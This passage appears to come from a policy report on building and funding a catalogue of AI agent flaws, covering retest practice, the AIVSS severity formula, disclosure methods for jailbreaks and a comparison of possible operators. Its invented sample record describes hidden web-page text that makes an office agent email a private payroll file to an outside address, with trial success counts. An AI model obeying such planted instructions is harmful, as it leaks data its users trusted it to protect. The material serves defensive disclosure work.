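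Repeating the original attack may show only that the developer has blocked one wording. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading agents' safeguards, has an assessor run the exact release in a separate environment and test it with previously unseen attacks. A good result also goes out of date, because the next model update could bring the flaw back. A record should therefore give a date for the next retest, and any change to the configuration should bring that date forward.

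Some fixes need much less testing. If the developer removes the agent's ability to email outside addresses, hidden text can no longer make it send the file that way, and an administrator can check the setting directly. The record should distinguish fixes that block a route from fixes that only make the failure less frequent, because customers can rely much more on the first kind.

### Two published lists of fields

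In 2024, Fazelnia and colleagues proposed 15 minimum fields for an AI vulnerability record: an identifier, model details, weakness type, root cause, impact, severity, affected products, exploitability, description, mitigation, references, report date, reporter, vendor and status. They also proposed supporting the record with an AI bill of materials, which lists what went into a system, including its training data, settings and software dependencies.

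OWASP's severity score for agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), has a reporting format. The table compares the two with the fields that a record of an agent failure needs.

| Field | Fazelnia and colleagues | AIVSS report |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Part of the model details | Optional |
| Instructions, tools and permissions | Partly, through the bill of materials | Only as ratings, such as 0.5 for tools |
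| Trials and successes | None | None |
| Fix | Mitigation and status | A rating of how strong the mitigation is |
| Retest date | None | None |

The sample record from Fazelnia and colleagues shows what goes wrong without these fields. It describes an attack that reveals whether a particular person's data was used to train a model, and covers services from Google and Amazon. It lists the version as "2017" and the status as "Resolved with defensive techniques", so a customer can't tell which company applied which defence, how well it worked or whether anyone tested it again.

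Fazelnia and colleagues list unpredictable behaviour among the unsolved problems and suggest reassessing flaws periodically. Bieringer and colleagues wrote that there was little experience of what a minimum set should contain, and that they knew of no reporting procedure that captured the varied conditions in which agents work.

### AIVSS, a severity score for agents

CVSS can give low scores to flaws in agents. *SkillVetBench* (2026) examined skills, add-ons that give an agent new abilities. Prompt injection flaws had a mean CVSS score of only 3.57. Data exposure flaws had a mean of 1.84, even though an AI judge found those cases suspicious. The judge could be wrong, so the low scores are not clear evidence of an error in CVSS.

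AIVSS raises the CVSS score according to what the agent can do. Huang (2026), one of the project's leaders, announced version 0.8 in March 2026, and the security company Spektion still listed it as the current version in the middle of the year. OWASP defines the score with two formulas:

- uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

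The factor total comes from ten features of the agent, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1:

- how freely it acts without human approval
- how powerful its tools are
- whether ordinary language controls it
- how much it uses information about its surroundings
- how much its behaviour varies
- how hard its decisions are to trace
- how long it remembers things
- whether it can switch identities
- whether it works with other agents
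- whether it can modify itself

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1 and the factor total is 6.5:

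- uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98
- AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

The flaw moves from "low" to "high". OWASP says in such cases the developer should restrict the agent instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. This is sensible for prompt injection, which may have no complete fix.

The AIVSS formula can give high scores to flaws with low CVSS scores. If an agent has a factor total of 6.5, a flaw with a working demonstration would score 6.3 even if its CVSS score were zero, and would be rated "high" if its CVSS score were 1.8 or more. OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, yet seven are rated critical and the other three high. OWASP also advises users to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so AIVSS would not help a team choose among the seven critical flaws.

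A single judgement can also move a flaw into another severity band. OWASP gave the assistant the maximum score for self-modification because the assistant updates its own goal. *Beyond the Mandate*, which used AIVSS version 0.5, counted self-modification only if an agent could change things like its code, prompt or tools. If the assistant scored zero on this factor, its total would be 5.5 and its severity 6.3, or "medium". Disagreements about the CVSS score that AIVSS starts from also affect the AIVSS score.

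The mitigation factor reduces the whole score, including the part that comes from CVSS, so an AIVSS score can fall below the CVSS score that OWASP calls a "baseline risk floor". Strong protection would take OWASP's first example from a CVSS score of 9.4 to an AIVSS score of 6.6. OWASP describes the factor's value of 0.67 as provisional and plans to adjust it when it has data from real use.

For a catalogue, the most serious omission from AIVSS is the success rate. AIVSS rates how variable the agent is, not how often the attack succeeds, so an attack that works once in 100 attempts can get the same score as one that works 99 times. The score also depends on the version of the formula. For the same inputs, version 0.8 would give 7.2, while version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score and the factor total, would give 4.3 before any adjustment for threat or mitigation.

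A catalogue could avoid much of this by using plain levels. The curl project gave up on CVSS and now rates its own flaws as low, medium, high or critical, as *CVSS is dead to us* (2025) explains. This works because curl's security team knows the program very well. The people running an outside catalogue would know less about each agent, so they should publish the reasons for a rating along with any score.

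### Publishing a flaw that still works

A CVE record can describe a buffer overflow without giving attackers a working program. A jailbreak is harder to describe safely because the attack is a piece of text that any reader can paste into another model. If it works on ten companies' models, a full description is unsafe to publish until all ten have dealt with it, which may never happen. A catalogue can publish part of the record in three main ways.

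| Method | What the public sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered access | A summary, while approved suppliers and researchers also see the attack | Somebody has to approve people, and any of them could leak it |
| Delayed detail | A summary now and the attack on a set date | The attack may still work on that date |
| Hashed test cases | A summary and a digital fingerprint of the test file | The fingerprint doesn't help anyone build a defence |

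A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a different code, and a good hash function makes it impractical to work backwards from the code to the file. A tester who publishes the hash today can reveal the file next year and prove that nobody has altered it since. This is particularly useful for retests. The tester can keep some attacks secret so that developers can't train against them, and still show later that everyone faced the same test. But comparing hashes can't show that two people found similar attacks, because any difference in wording changes the hash. Very short texts also need random data added before hashing, or an outsider could guess them.

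Bieringer and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could publish a demonstration on a substitute model after checking that it reproduces the original flaw. For example, if a certain string makes a private model repeat its training data, the third party could show the same effect on a public model. This would protect the company's secrets, but attackers could learn the method from it.

Delaying publication of the attack details is the best choice when one supplier can block the attack by a known date. For a jailbreak that works on many models, tiered access is safer, with regular checks on whether the attack still works. In both cases the public record should give the affected configurations, the success counts and any protective setting from the start, because customers can use these without seeing the attack.

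### A sample record

This record and the companies, products and results in it are invented. It describes a version of the payroll leak. Software could fill in some of the fields, much as the tools Majumdar describes turn results from the testing programs garak and Inspect AI into AVID records.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AGENT-2026-0001. No CVE number |
| Summary | Hidden text on a web page can make the agent email a private file to an outside address |
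| Dates | Found 5 October 2026, reported 6 October, published 16 November |
| Finder | Example University |
| Agent | Acme Office Agent, build 4.2.1 |
| Model | Example Labs M-5, hosted, build of 12 September 2026 |
| Instructions | Acme default prompt, revision 88 |
| Tools | Web reader 2.0, file search 1.4, email 3.1 |
| Permissions | Opens all staff files. Sends email to any address without approval |
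| Weakness type | CWE-1427 |
| Definition of success | A dummy payroll file arrives at the test address |
| Results, 5 to 7 October | Wording A: 26 of 100 trials (95% range 18% to 35%). Wording B: 4 of 100 (2% to 10%) |
| Parts that matter | With wording A, 11 of 100 with another model, and 0 of 100 with outside email blocked |
| Severity | High. CVSS v4.0: 7.1. AIVSS v0.8: 8.5, with a factor total of 5 and no mitigation |
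| Known attacks | None as of 16 November 2026 |
| Protective setting | Block email to outside addresses. This closes the email route |
| Supplier's change | New filter in build 4.2.2, released 9 November |
| Threshold for "fixed" | No leaks in 299 trials with new wordings |
| Retest, 12 November | Build 4.2.2, other parts unchanged: 2 leaks in 299 trials |
| Status | Rate reduced, not fixed |
| Next retest | 12 February 2027, or after any change to the model, instructions, tools or permissions |
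| Restricted material | Attack text and test pages, available to affected suppliers and approved testers. Access review on 12 February 2027 |
| Hash of the test file | Published with the record |

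## Who should run and pay for a catalogue of agent failures

Someone would have to give the payroll leak a number, check the finder's results, keep the attack text secret and arrange the February retest. CVE and the NVD have long done similar work for ordinary software, and many of their worst problems came from contracts and budgets. The table draws on that history to list what the operator of an agent catalogue would need.

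| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| Money that does not depend on one yearly renewal | CVE came within a day of stopping in April 2025, and the NVD lost about half its funding when CISA did not renew an agreement |
| A mandate with stated service levels | Until 2026 NIST had no deadline for analysing exploited flaws, so nobody could say when it was late |
| Independence from the companies listed | A supplier that decides whether its own flaw gets a number has a reason to refuse |
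| Work that can grow with the number of reports | NIST analysed a record number of flaws in 2025, and its backlog still grew |
| Trusted handling of unpublished flaws | A jailbreak that works on ten models is a ready-made attack, so finders will not send it to an office that might leak it |
| Acceptance abroad | If governments start separate lists, users will have to match the numbers by hand |
| Open data | If the operator fails, another body can copy the records and carry on |

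Some of these requirements conflict. Open data lets a successor copy the public records but not the secret attack texts, and without those nobody can repeat the original tests. The operator should therefore deposit the restricted files with a second trusted body from the start. Independence is also hard to combine with steady funding, because the companies most able to pay are the ones whose products would appear in the catalogue.

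The mandate should set numerical targets. If NIST had been required in 2024 to analyse nine in ten reports within ten working days and publish the results every month, it would have been clear within weeks that NIST needed help. An instruction to analyse flaws "promptly" would not have helped the NVD's users. Many people already considered the NVD essential, but "operational importance" does not give a service "legal permanence", a distinction Beardsley drew when writing about CVE for runZero.

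### How aviation separates the payer from the operator

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA (2021), the United pilots had told their company, but it had no way to share the warning with other airlines.

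The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 to share such warnings. Pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics can report dangerous situations to it in confidence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system, and NASA runs it. Unlike the FAA, NASA can't punish pilots, so they have less to fear from admitting a mistake to it.

The FAA also gives limited immunity from penalties to people who report. A NASA briefing lists some of the conditions. The person must send the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it, and must not have another violation on record from the previous five years. Accidents and crimes do not qualify.

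By September 2017 the system had received more than 1,485,000 reports and issued more than 6,350 alerts (NASA, 2017), or about one alert for every 234 reports. NASA also removes identifying details from reports and puts them in a public database, which users search up to 36,000 times a year (NASA, 2021).

A similar office could take confidential reports about agents. An engineer who saw an agent send the wrong file could report it to staff who had no power to fine the engineer's employer. But the FAA can promise immunity because it is the authority that would otherwise punish the pilot. No single authority can promise the same to a researcher who tests an agent, so Congress would have to pass a law to protect researchers.

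Aviation is also a poor model for the public part of a catalogue, because customers have to know which agent leaks files, while an airline can learn from a near miss without knowing which crew was involved.

Separating the payer from the operator did not increase funding either. Linda Connell, then the system's director, told InvestigateWest, "We've been flat-funded since 1997", although reports were reaching record numbers. About ten part-time experts could still review every report within three days because they mainly had to read the reports. Ten people could not run hundreds of tests on each of several hundred agents in the same time.

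### Why FIRST can look after CVSS

In 2005, a US government advisory council published the first version of CVSS and chose FIRST, the international association of incident response teams, to maintain it. FIRST still does, through a committee with members from companies, governments and research organisations. The committee produced major new versions in 2007, 2015 and 2023, and anyone can use them for free.

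FIRST is funded by membership fees, conferences and sponsors, so it doesn't rely on one government contract. Its members come from many countries, which helps make the standard acceptable outside the United States. Most importantly, CNAs, CISA and NIST score the flaws rather than FIRST, so a doubling of CVE records adds very little to FIRST's costs.

An agent catalogue could use a similar committee to maintain its record format, its rules for counting flaws and its taxonomy. This arrangement would not pay for analysis, and every new report adds to the analysis needed. A committee also can't make people apply its rules consistently, as the inspector general's test of CVSS scoring showed.

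### The 2024 bills and their successor

Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis proposed a larger role for the existing system in May 2024. In their summary of the bill, Warner and Tillis (2024), in *The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, cited aviation as an industry in which incident reporting had strengthened safety culture. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) had four main provisions on flaws and incidents:

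- Within 180 days, NIST would start updating the NVD to include AI security vulnerabilities "to the greatest extent practicable".
- CISA would do the same for CVE, also within 180 days.
- Both agencies would work out which AI vulnerabilities did not fit and develop another process for them.
- Within a year, NIST and CISA would open a public database of AI incidents, with voluntary reports and a single identifier for all reports of the same incident.

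This division was sensible because it kept ordinary flaws in the existing system and made somebody responsible for the rest. But the bill gave NIST no money, and in May 2024 NIST was still trying to restart its analysis of ordinary flaws. The bill also counted a flaw as an AI security vulnerability only if a third party could exploit it, so a case of an agent deleting emails by mistake would have belonged only in the incident database, if anywhere.

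Representatives Deborah Ross, Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer introduced a House version in September 2024. The text from the House Science Committee (2024) was worded more cautiously and directed NIST to start updating the NVD "as appropriate". The committee approved the bill by voice vote five days after its introduction.

CyberScoop's *House panel moves bill that adds AI systems to National Vulnerability Database* (2024) reports that NIST's new duties were "subject to the availability of appropriations". Ross acknowledged that the NVD already had "significant funding and scaling challenges". Another member, Bill Posey, supported the bill but wanted clearer definitions of terms like "substantial artificial intelligence security incident". His concern was justified, since the lack of agreed definitions later led AVID to pause its own list of AI vulnerabilities.

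Both bills expired without becoming law when that Congress ended in January 2025. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee, and LegiList's *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* shows no action on the House bill after the committee vote.

Rep. Deborah Ross's proposal returned in the next Congress as part of the American Leadership in AI Act, a package of more than 20 bills, according to her office. In June 2026 the House Science Committee also approved a new version as a separate bill, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act. The committee records the vote as 29 to 0.

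The new version is much broader. The House Science Committee's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) defines an AI flaw in almost the same words as Longpre and colleagues, and adds that a flaw need not involve malicious intent or harm. This definition would therefore cover both the payroll leak and the accidentally deleted emails. NIST would have to create a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one, and could choose a university or research institution to maintain it.

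The bill still provides no money and sets no time limit for handling a report. Its only deadline is for NIST, which must report to Congress within three years. After the committee vote, the office of Rep. Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she hoped the House would take up the bills before the end of the Congress. In September, Sabin (2026) wrote in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* that other AI bills had not made much progress. This bill will expire if it does not pass both chambers before the Congress ends in early January 2027.

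### Comparing the candidates

The table gives a rough judgement of five possible operators as of early December 2026. "Untested" means the candidate has not yet done the work on the scale needed. The entries for the AI information-sharing centre are based on how similar centres work, because the government was still planning it when officials last described its progress.

| Requirement | CVE under CISA and MITRE | NIST and its AI centre | Non-profit | AI information-sharing centre | EU agency |
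|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady money | No | No | No | Untested | Partly |
| Mandate and service levels | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Independence | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Room to grow | Partly | No | No | Untested | Untested |
| Unpublished flaws | Partly | Untested | Untested | Yes | Untested |
| Acceptance abroad | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Open data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

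### CVE under CISA and MITRE

More than 530 organisations can assign CVE numbers, security tools already recognise those numbers, and CVE has an appeals process. MITRE also runs CWE and ATLAS, so it could link an agent flaw to the underlying mistake and to the attacker's method. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, argues that building on this infrastructure is the fastest way to get new AI standards accepted. It also wants CVE to cover harmful artefacts, such as poisoned datasets and models with hidden backdoors.

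But CISA still pays for CVE year by year, and the law allows the agency to run the programme without requiring it to. The proposed amendment to the defence bill would have made running it a requirement but would not have fixed the year-by-year funding. CISA may also lack political support for a larger role in AI. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that the agency was missing from public discussions of the new task force. In June, President Trump had ordered the Treasury, the National Cyber Director's office, the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency to set up the vulnerability clearinghouse now called Gold Eagle, according to *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (Claims Journal, 2026).

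CISA's supporters can reply that the other agencies lack its contacts with the operators of critical infrastructure. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with those operators without CISA. The contacts would help a catalogue get warnings to hospitals and power companies, but CISA would still need money to pay analysts.

CVE's definition of a vulnerability is a harder obstacle, because widening it to cover every kind of model misbehaviour would give patching teams many entries they couldn't act on. CVE should keep numbering the agent flaws that fit its rules, but a different catalogue would suit the rest better.

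### NIST and its AI centre

NIST has a specialist office for this subject, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. Its staff already evaluate AI models, which the NVD's analysts do not. NIST also sells no agents and has decades of experience getting companies to agree on standards.

NIST's record with the NVD is a strong argument against having it run an agent catalogue. NIST failed to replace its contractor in time. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General also found that the NVD's contract analysts were spending part of their time on other work, such as answering emails, while the backlog grew. An agent catalogue inside NIST could lose staff time to other work in the same way.

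CAISI has little money to spare. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. A bill from Obernolte would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. He called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. The authorisation would not guarantee the money, since Congress would still have to appropriate it each year.

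NIST may also get other work on agents. Sabin describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill that would give NIST a year to write security standards for organisations that use agents. These organisations would keep a "continuous, machine-readable inventory" of their agents. With such an inventory, a company could automatically compare its agents with the catalogue's records, much as scanners now use CPE names. But writing the standards would take up the time of experts whom the catalogue also needs.

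The best answer to these objections is in the Flaw Reporting Act, which lets NIST hand the database to a university or research institution. NIST could then organise the work on definitions and leave the daily work to staff who do nothing else. The agreement would need to prevent a repeat of February 2024, for example by requiring a new operator to start training three months before the old one leaves.

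### A non-profit

The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance already runs AVID, a database designed for AI failures that can accept flaws CVE's rules exclude. The CVE Foundation's founders helped govern a numbering programme used around the world. A non-profit could also put people from several governments on its board without an act of Congress.

Neither organisation has shown that it can pay for a large staff. The AI Incident Database, which another non-profit runs, depends so heavily on one editor that much of the work might stop if that person left. Donations from AI companies could pay for more editors, but a company that supplied 40% of the budget could threaten to stop donating whenever it disliked a record.

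A non-profit could reduce this risk by accepting no more than 10% of its budget from any one source and asking for multi-year pledges. Its fundraisers should have no say in which records it publishes. FIRST has lasted for decades as a membership organisation, but its work on CVSS costs much less than testing agents, so a non-profit would probably still need public money.

### The AI information-sharing centre

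Water companies, banks and hospitals have information-sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), through which organisations in the same industry exchange warnings about attacks. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a similar centre for AI security, the AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

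Progress was slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that the plan was still a "pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials were still discussing how to avoid duplicating what companies already had. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own centre, had raised a similar concern in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* and argued for using the existing centres. Gold Eagle, launched in July, now partly overlaps with the plan, since AI developers and essential services use it to share flaws that AI systems have found.

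An AI-ISAC would be most useful in the first hours after a discovery. If the model's developer, the agent's builder and the email provider were all members, they could receive the text that caused the payroll leak on the same day and block it together. Companies may also give a closed group details that they would never publish.

The same secrecy makes an ISAC unsuitable as a public catalogue. A small accounting firm that uses the agent but doesn't belong to the ISAC might never hear about the leak. The ISAC's members would also include the companies with the most to lose from publication. An ISAC could partly address these problems by agreeing to send a public summary to the catalogue after, say, 45 days, but someone outside the industry would have to enforce the deadline.

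The plan also depends on legislation. The think tank CNAS (2026) writes that the administration's approach relies heavily on voluntary cooperation under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats. If Congress let it lapse, companies' lawyers might advise them to share less.

### An EU or intergovernmental body

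ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, already runs a vulnerability database and supervises some of CVE's numbering authorities. EU law gives it a clearer duty to run its database than US law gives NIST for the NVD. The EU also plans its spending in seven-year frameworks, although it sets each agency's budget every year. ENISA's database therefore seems less likely to lose half its money suddenly, though it still could.

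Developers might be reluctant to share unpublished flaws with an EU body, since the European Commission can fine companies that break the AI Act. Aviation solved this problem by sending reports to NASA. The EU could similarly send reports to ENISA, which can't fine AI developers, and limit what ENISA passes to the Commission. Companies would still have to trust that limit to hold after a serious accident.

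American developers and officials might also resist a European catalogue. In September 2026 US officials urged other G20 members to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation, according to Sabin. The OECD might be more acceptable to both sides because the United States and many European countries belong to it. But its AI incident monitor works from news articles, and the OECD has little experience of keeping a flaw secret while several companies prepare fixes. It seems better suited to agreeing on definitions than to running the catalogue.

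### A rough cost estimate

The NVD offers a starting point for estimating the cost. CISA's contribution of nearly $3.8 million was about half of its funding in fiscal 2023, so the total was about $7.6 million. CVE gained 28,818 records that year, and NIST generally kept up with them:

$7.6 million ÷ 28,818 = about $264 a record

For 2025 the average cost is about $138 per record, assuming that NIST again contributed $3.8 million, added its one-off $2 million, and analysed 42,000 records. Some of the apparent saving came from work that CISA and CNAs did at their own expense. Both averages include the cost of running the website and managing staff, so analysing one extra record costs much less.

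An agent record could be much more expensive. NIST's analysts read what others have published and don't test the software. To confirm the payroll leak, somebody has to build a copy of the agent's setup, run the attack many times and change one part at a time. Retests add to the cost for as long as the record stays open.

The next table is only an illustration. It assumes that a test run costs 50 cents and a day of staff time costs $1,000. The run counts come from the invented record for the payroll leak.

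| Work | Calculation | Cost per record |
|---|---|---|
| Basic analysis | NVD average for 2023 | $264 |
| First tests | 400 runs and two staff days | $2,200 |
| Each retest | 299 runs and half a staff day | About $650 |

On these assumptions, 1,000 new records would cost about $2.5 million. Retesting 1,000 older records every three months would add $2.6 million a year. The total, about $5.1 million, is roughly half the maximum CAISI could receive for all its work in fiscal 2026. If suppliers fixed none of the flaws, there would be 2,000 older records by the third year, and retests alone would cost $5.2 million that year.

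Staff time accounts for most of this cost, so cheaper models would not help much unless they also did the setup. The operator could save far more by asking finders and suppliers to submit their own results and repeating one test in ten, which would cut the cost of 1,000 new and 1,000 older records to about $740,000 a year. The operator would have to choose those tests at random and keep the choice secret, or suppliers could be careful only when they expected a check. The estimate leaves out legal disputes and secure storage for attack texts, both of which could be expensive.

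### A federation with separate jobs

None of the five candidates meets every requirement, but no single organisation has to do everything. When NIST almost stopped analysing records in 2024, CVE kept issuing numbers because another organisation ran it under a separate contract, so users could still tell which flaw they were talking about.

The work on agents could be divided like this:

| Function | Possible operator | Reason |
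|---|---|---|
| Numbering | CVE for flaws that fit its rules, and one registry such as AVID's for the others | Users would have only two lists to connect |
| Taxonomy and record format | A membership body like FIRST, with help from MITRE and NIST | The cost hardly rises when reports increase |
| Confidential intake | The CERT Coordination Center, or a new office without enforcement powers | Finders need somebody who can keep secrets and contact several suppliers |
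| Analysis and retests | Several universities or testing laboratories | The others can continue if one loses its money |
| Public copies of the data | At least two organisations in different countries | Users keep the records if one government or operator withdraws |

Whoever found the payroll leak could send one FLARE-AI form to CERT, which would alert the model's developer, the agent's builder and the email provider. The registry would issue a number, and a laboratory would repeat the tests. If a CNA later decided the leak qualified as a vulnerability, the CVE record and the registry's record would link to each other.

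Parts of this arrangement already exist. Longpre and colleagues found that eight of the twelve reporting systems they compared had some way of coordinating with other organisations, but recipients seldom shared reports. They designed FLARE-AI to connect the existing systems instead of replacing them. Independent testers may also become easier to find. Sabin reports that Warner has introduced a bill under which the Federal Trade Commission would create independent bodies to check companies that sell AI agents. Those bodies could also test flaws for a catalogue.

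The main danger of a federation is that nobody takes responsibility for the whole catalogue. CISA and NIST duplicated each other's analysis even though both are in the same government, and independent organisations in several countries could easily do worse. A federation would need a written agreement that assigns each job to a named organisation, and a public status for each record showing who is working on it. It would also need a small coordinating office with the power to resolve duplicates and reassign work when a laboratory misses its deadlines.

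Different jobs could have different sources of money. Membership fees could support the taxonomy, as they support CVSS. Governments could share the cost of numbering and confidential intake through agreements of at least five years, with two years' notice before anyone leaves. AI companies could pay for much of the testing, but a fee for each record would punish a company for reporting its own flaws. A fee based on revenue from agents would avoid that problem and bring in more money as people used agents more.
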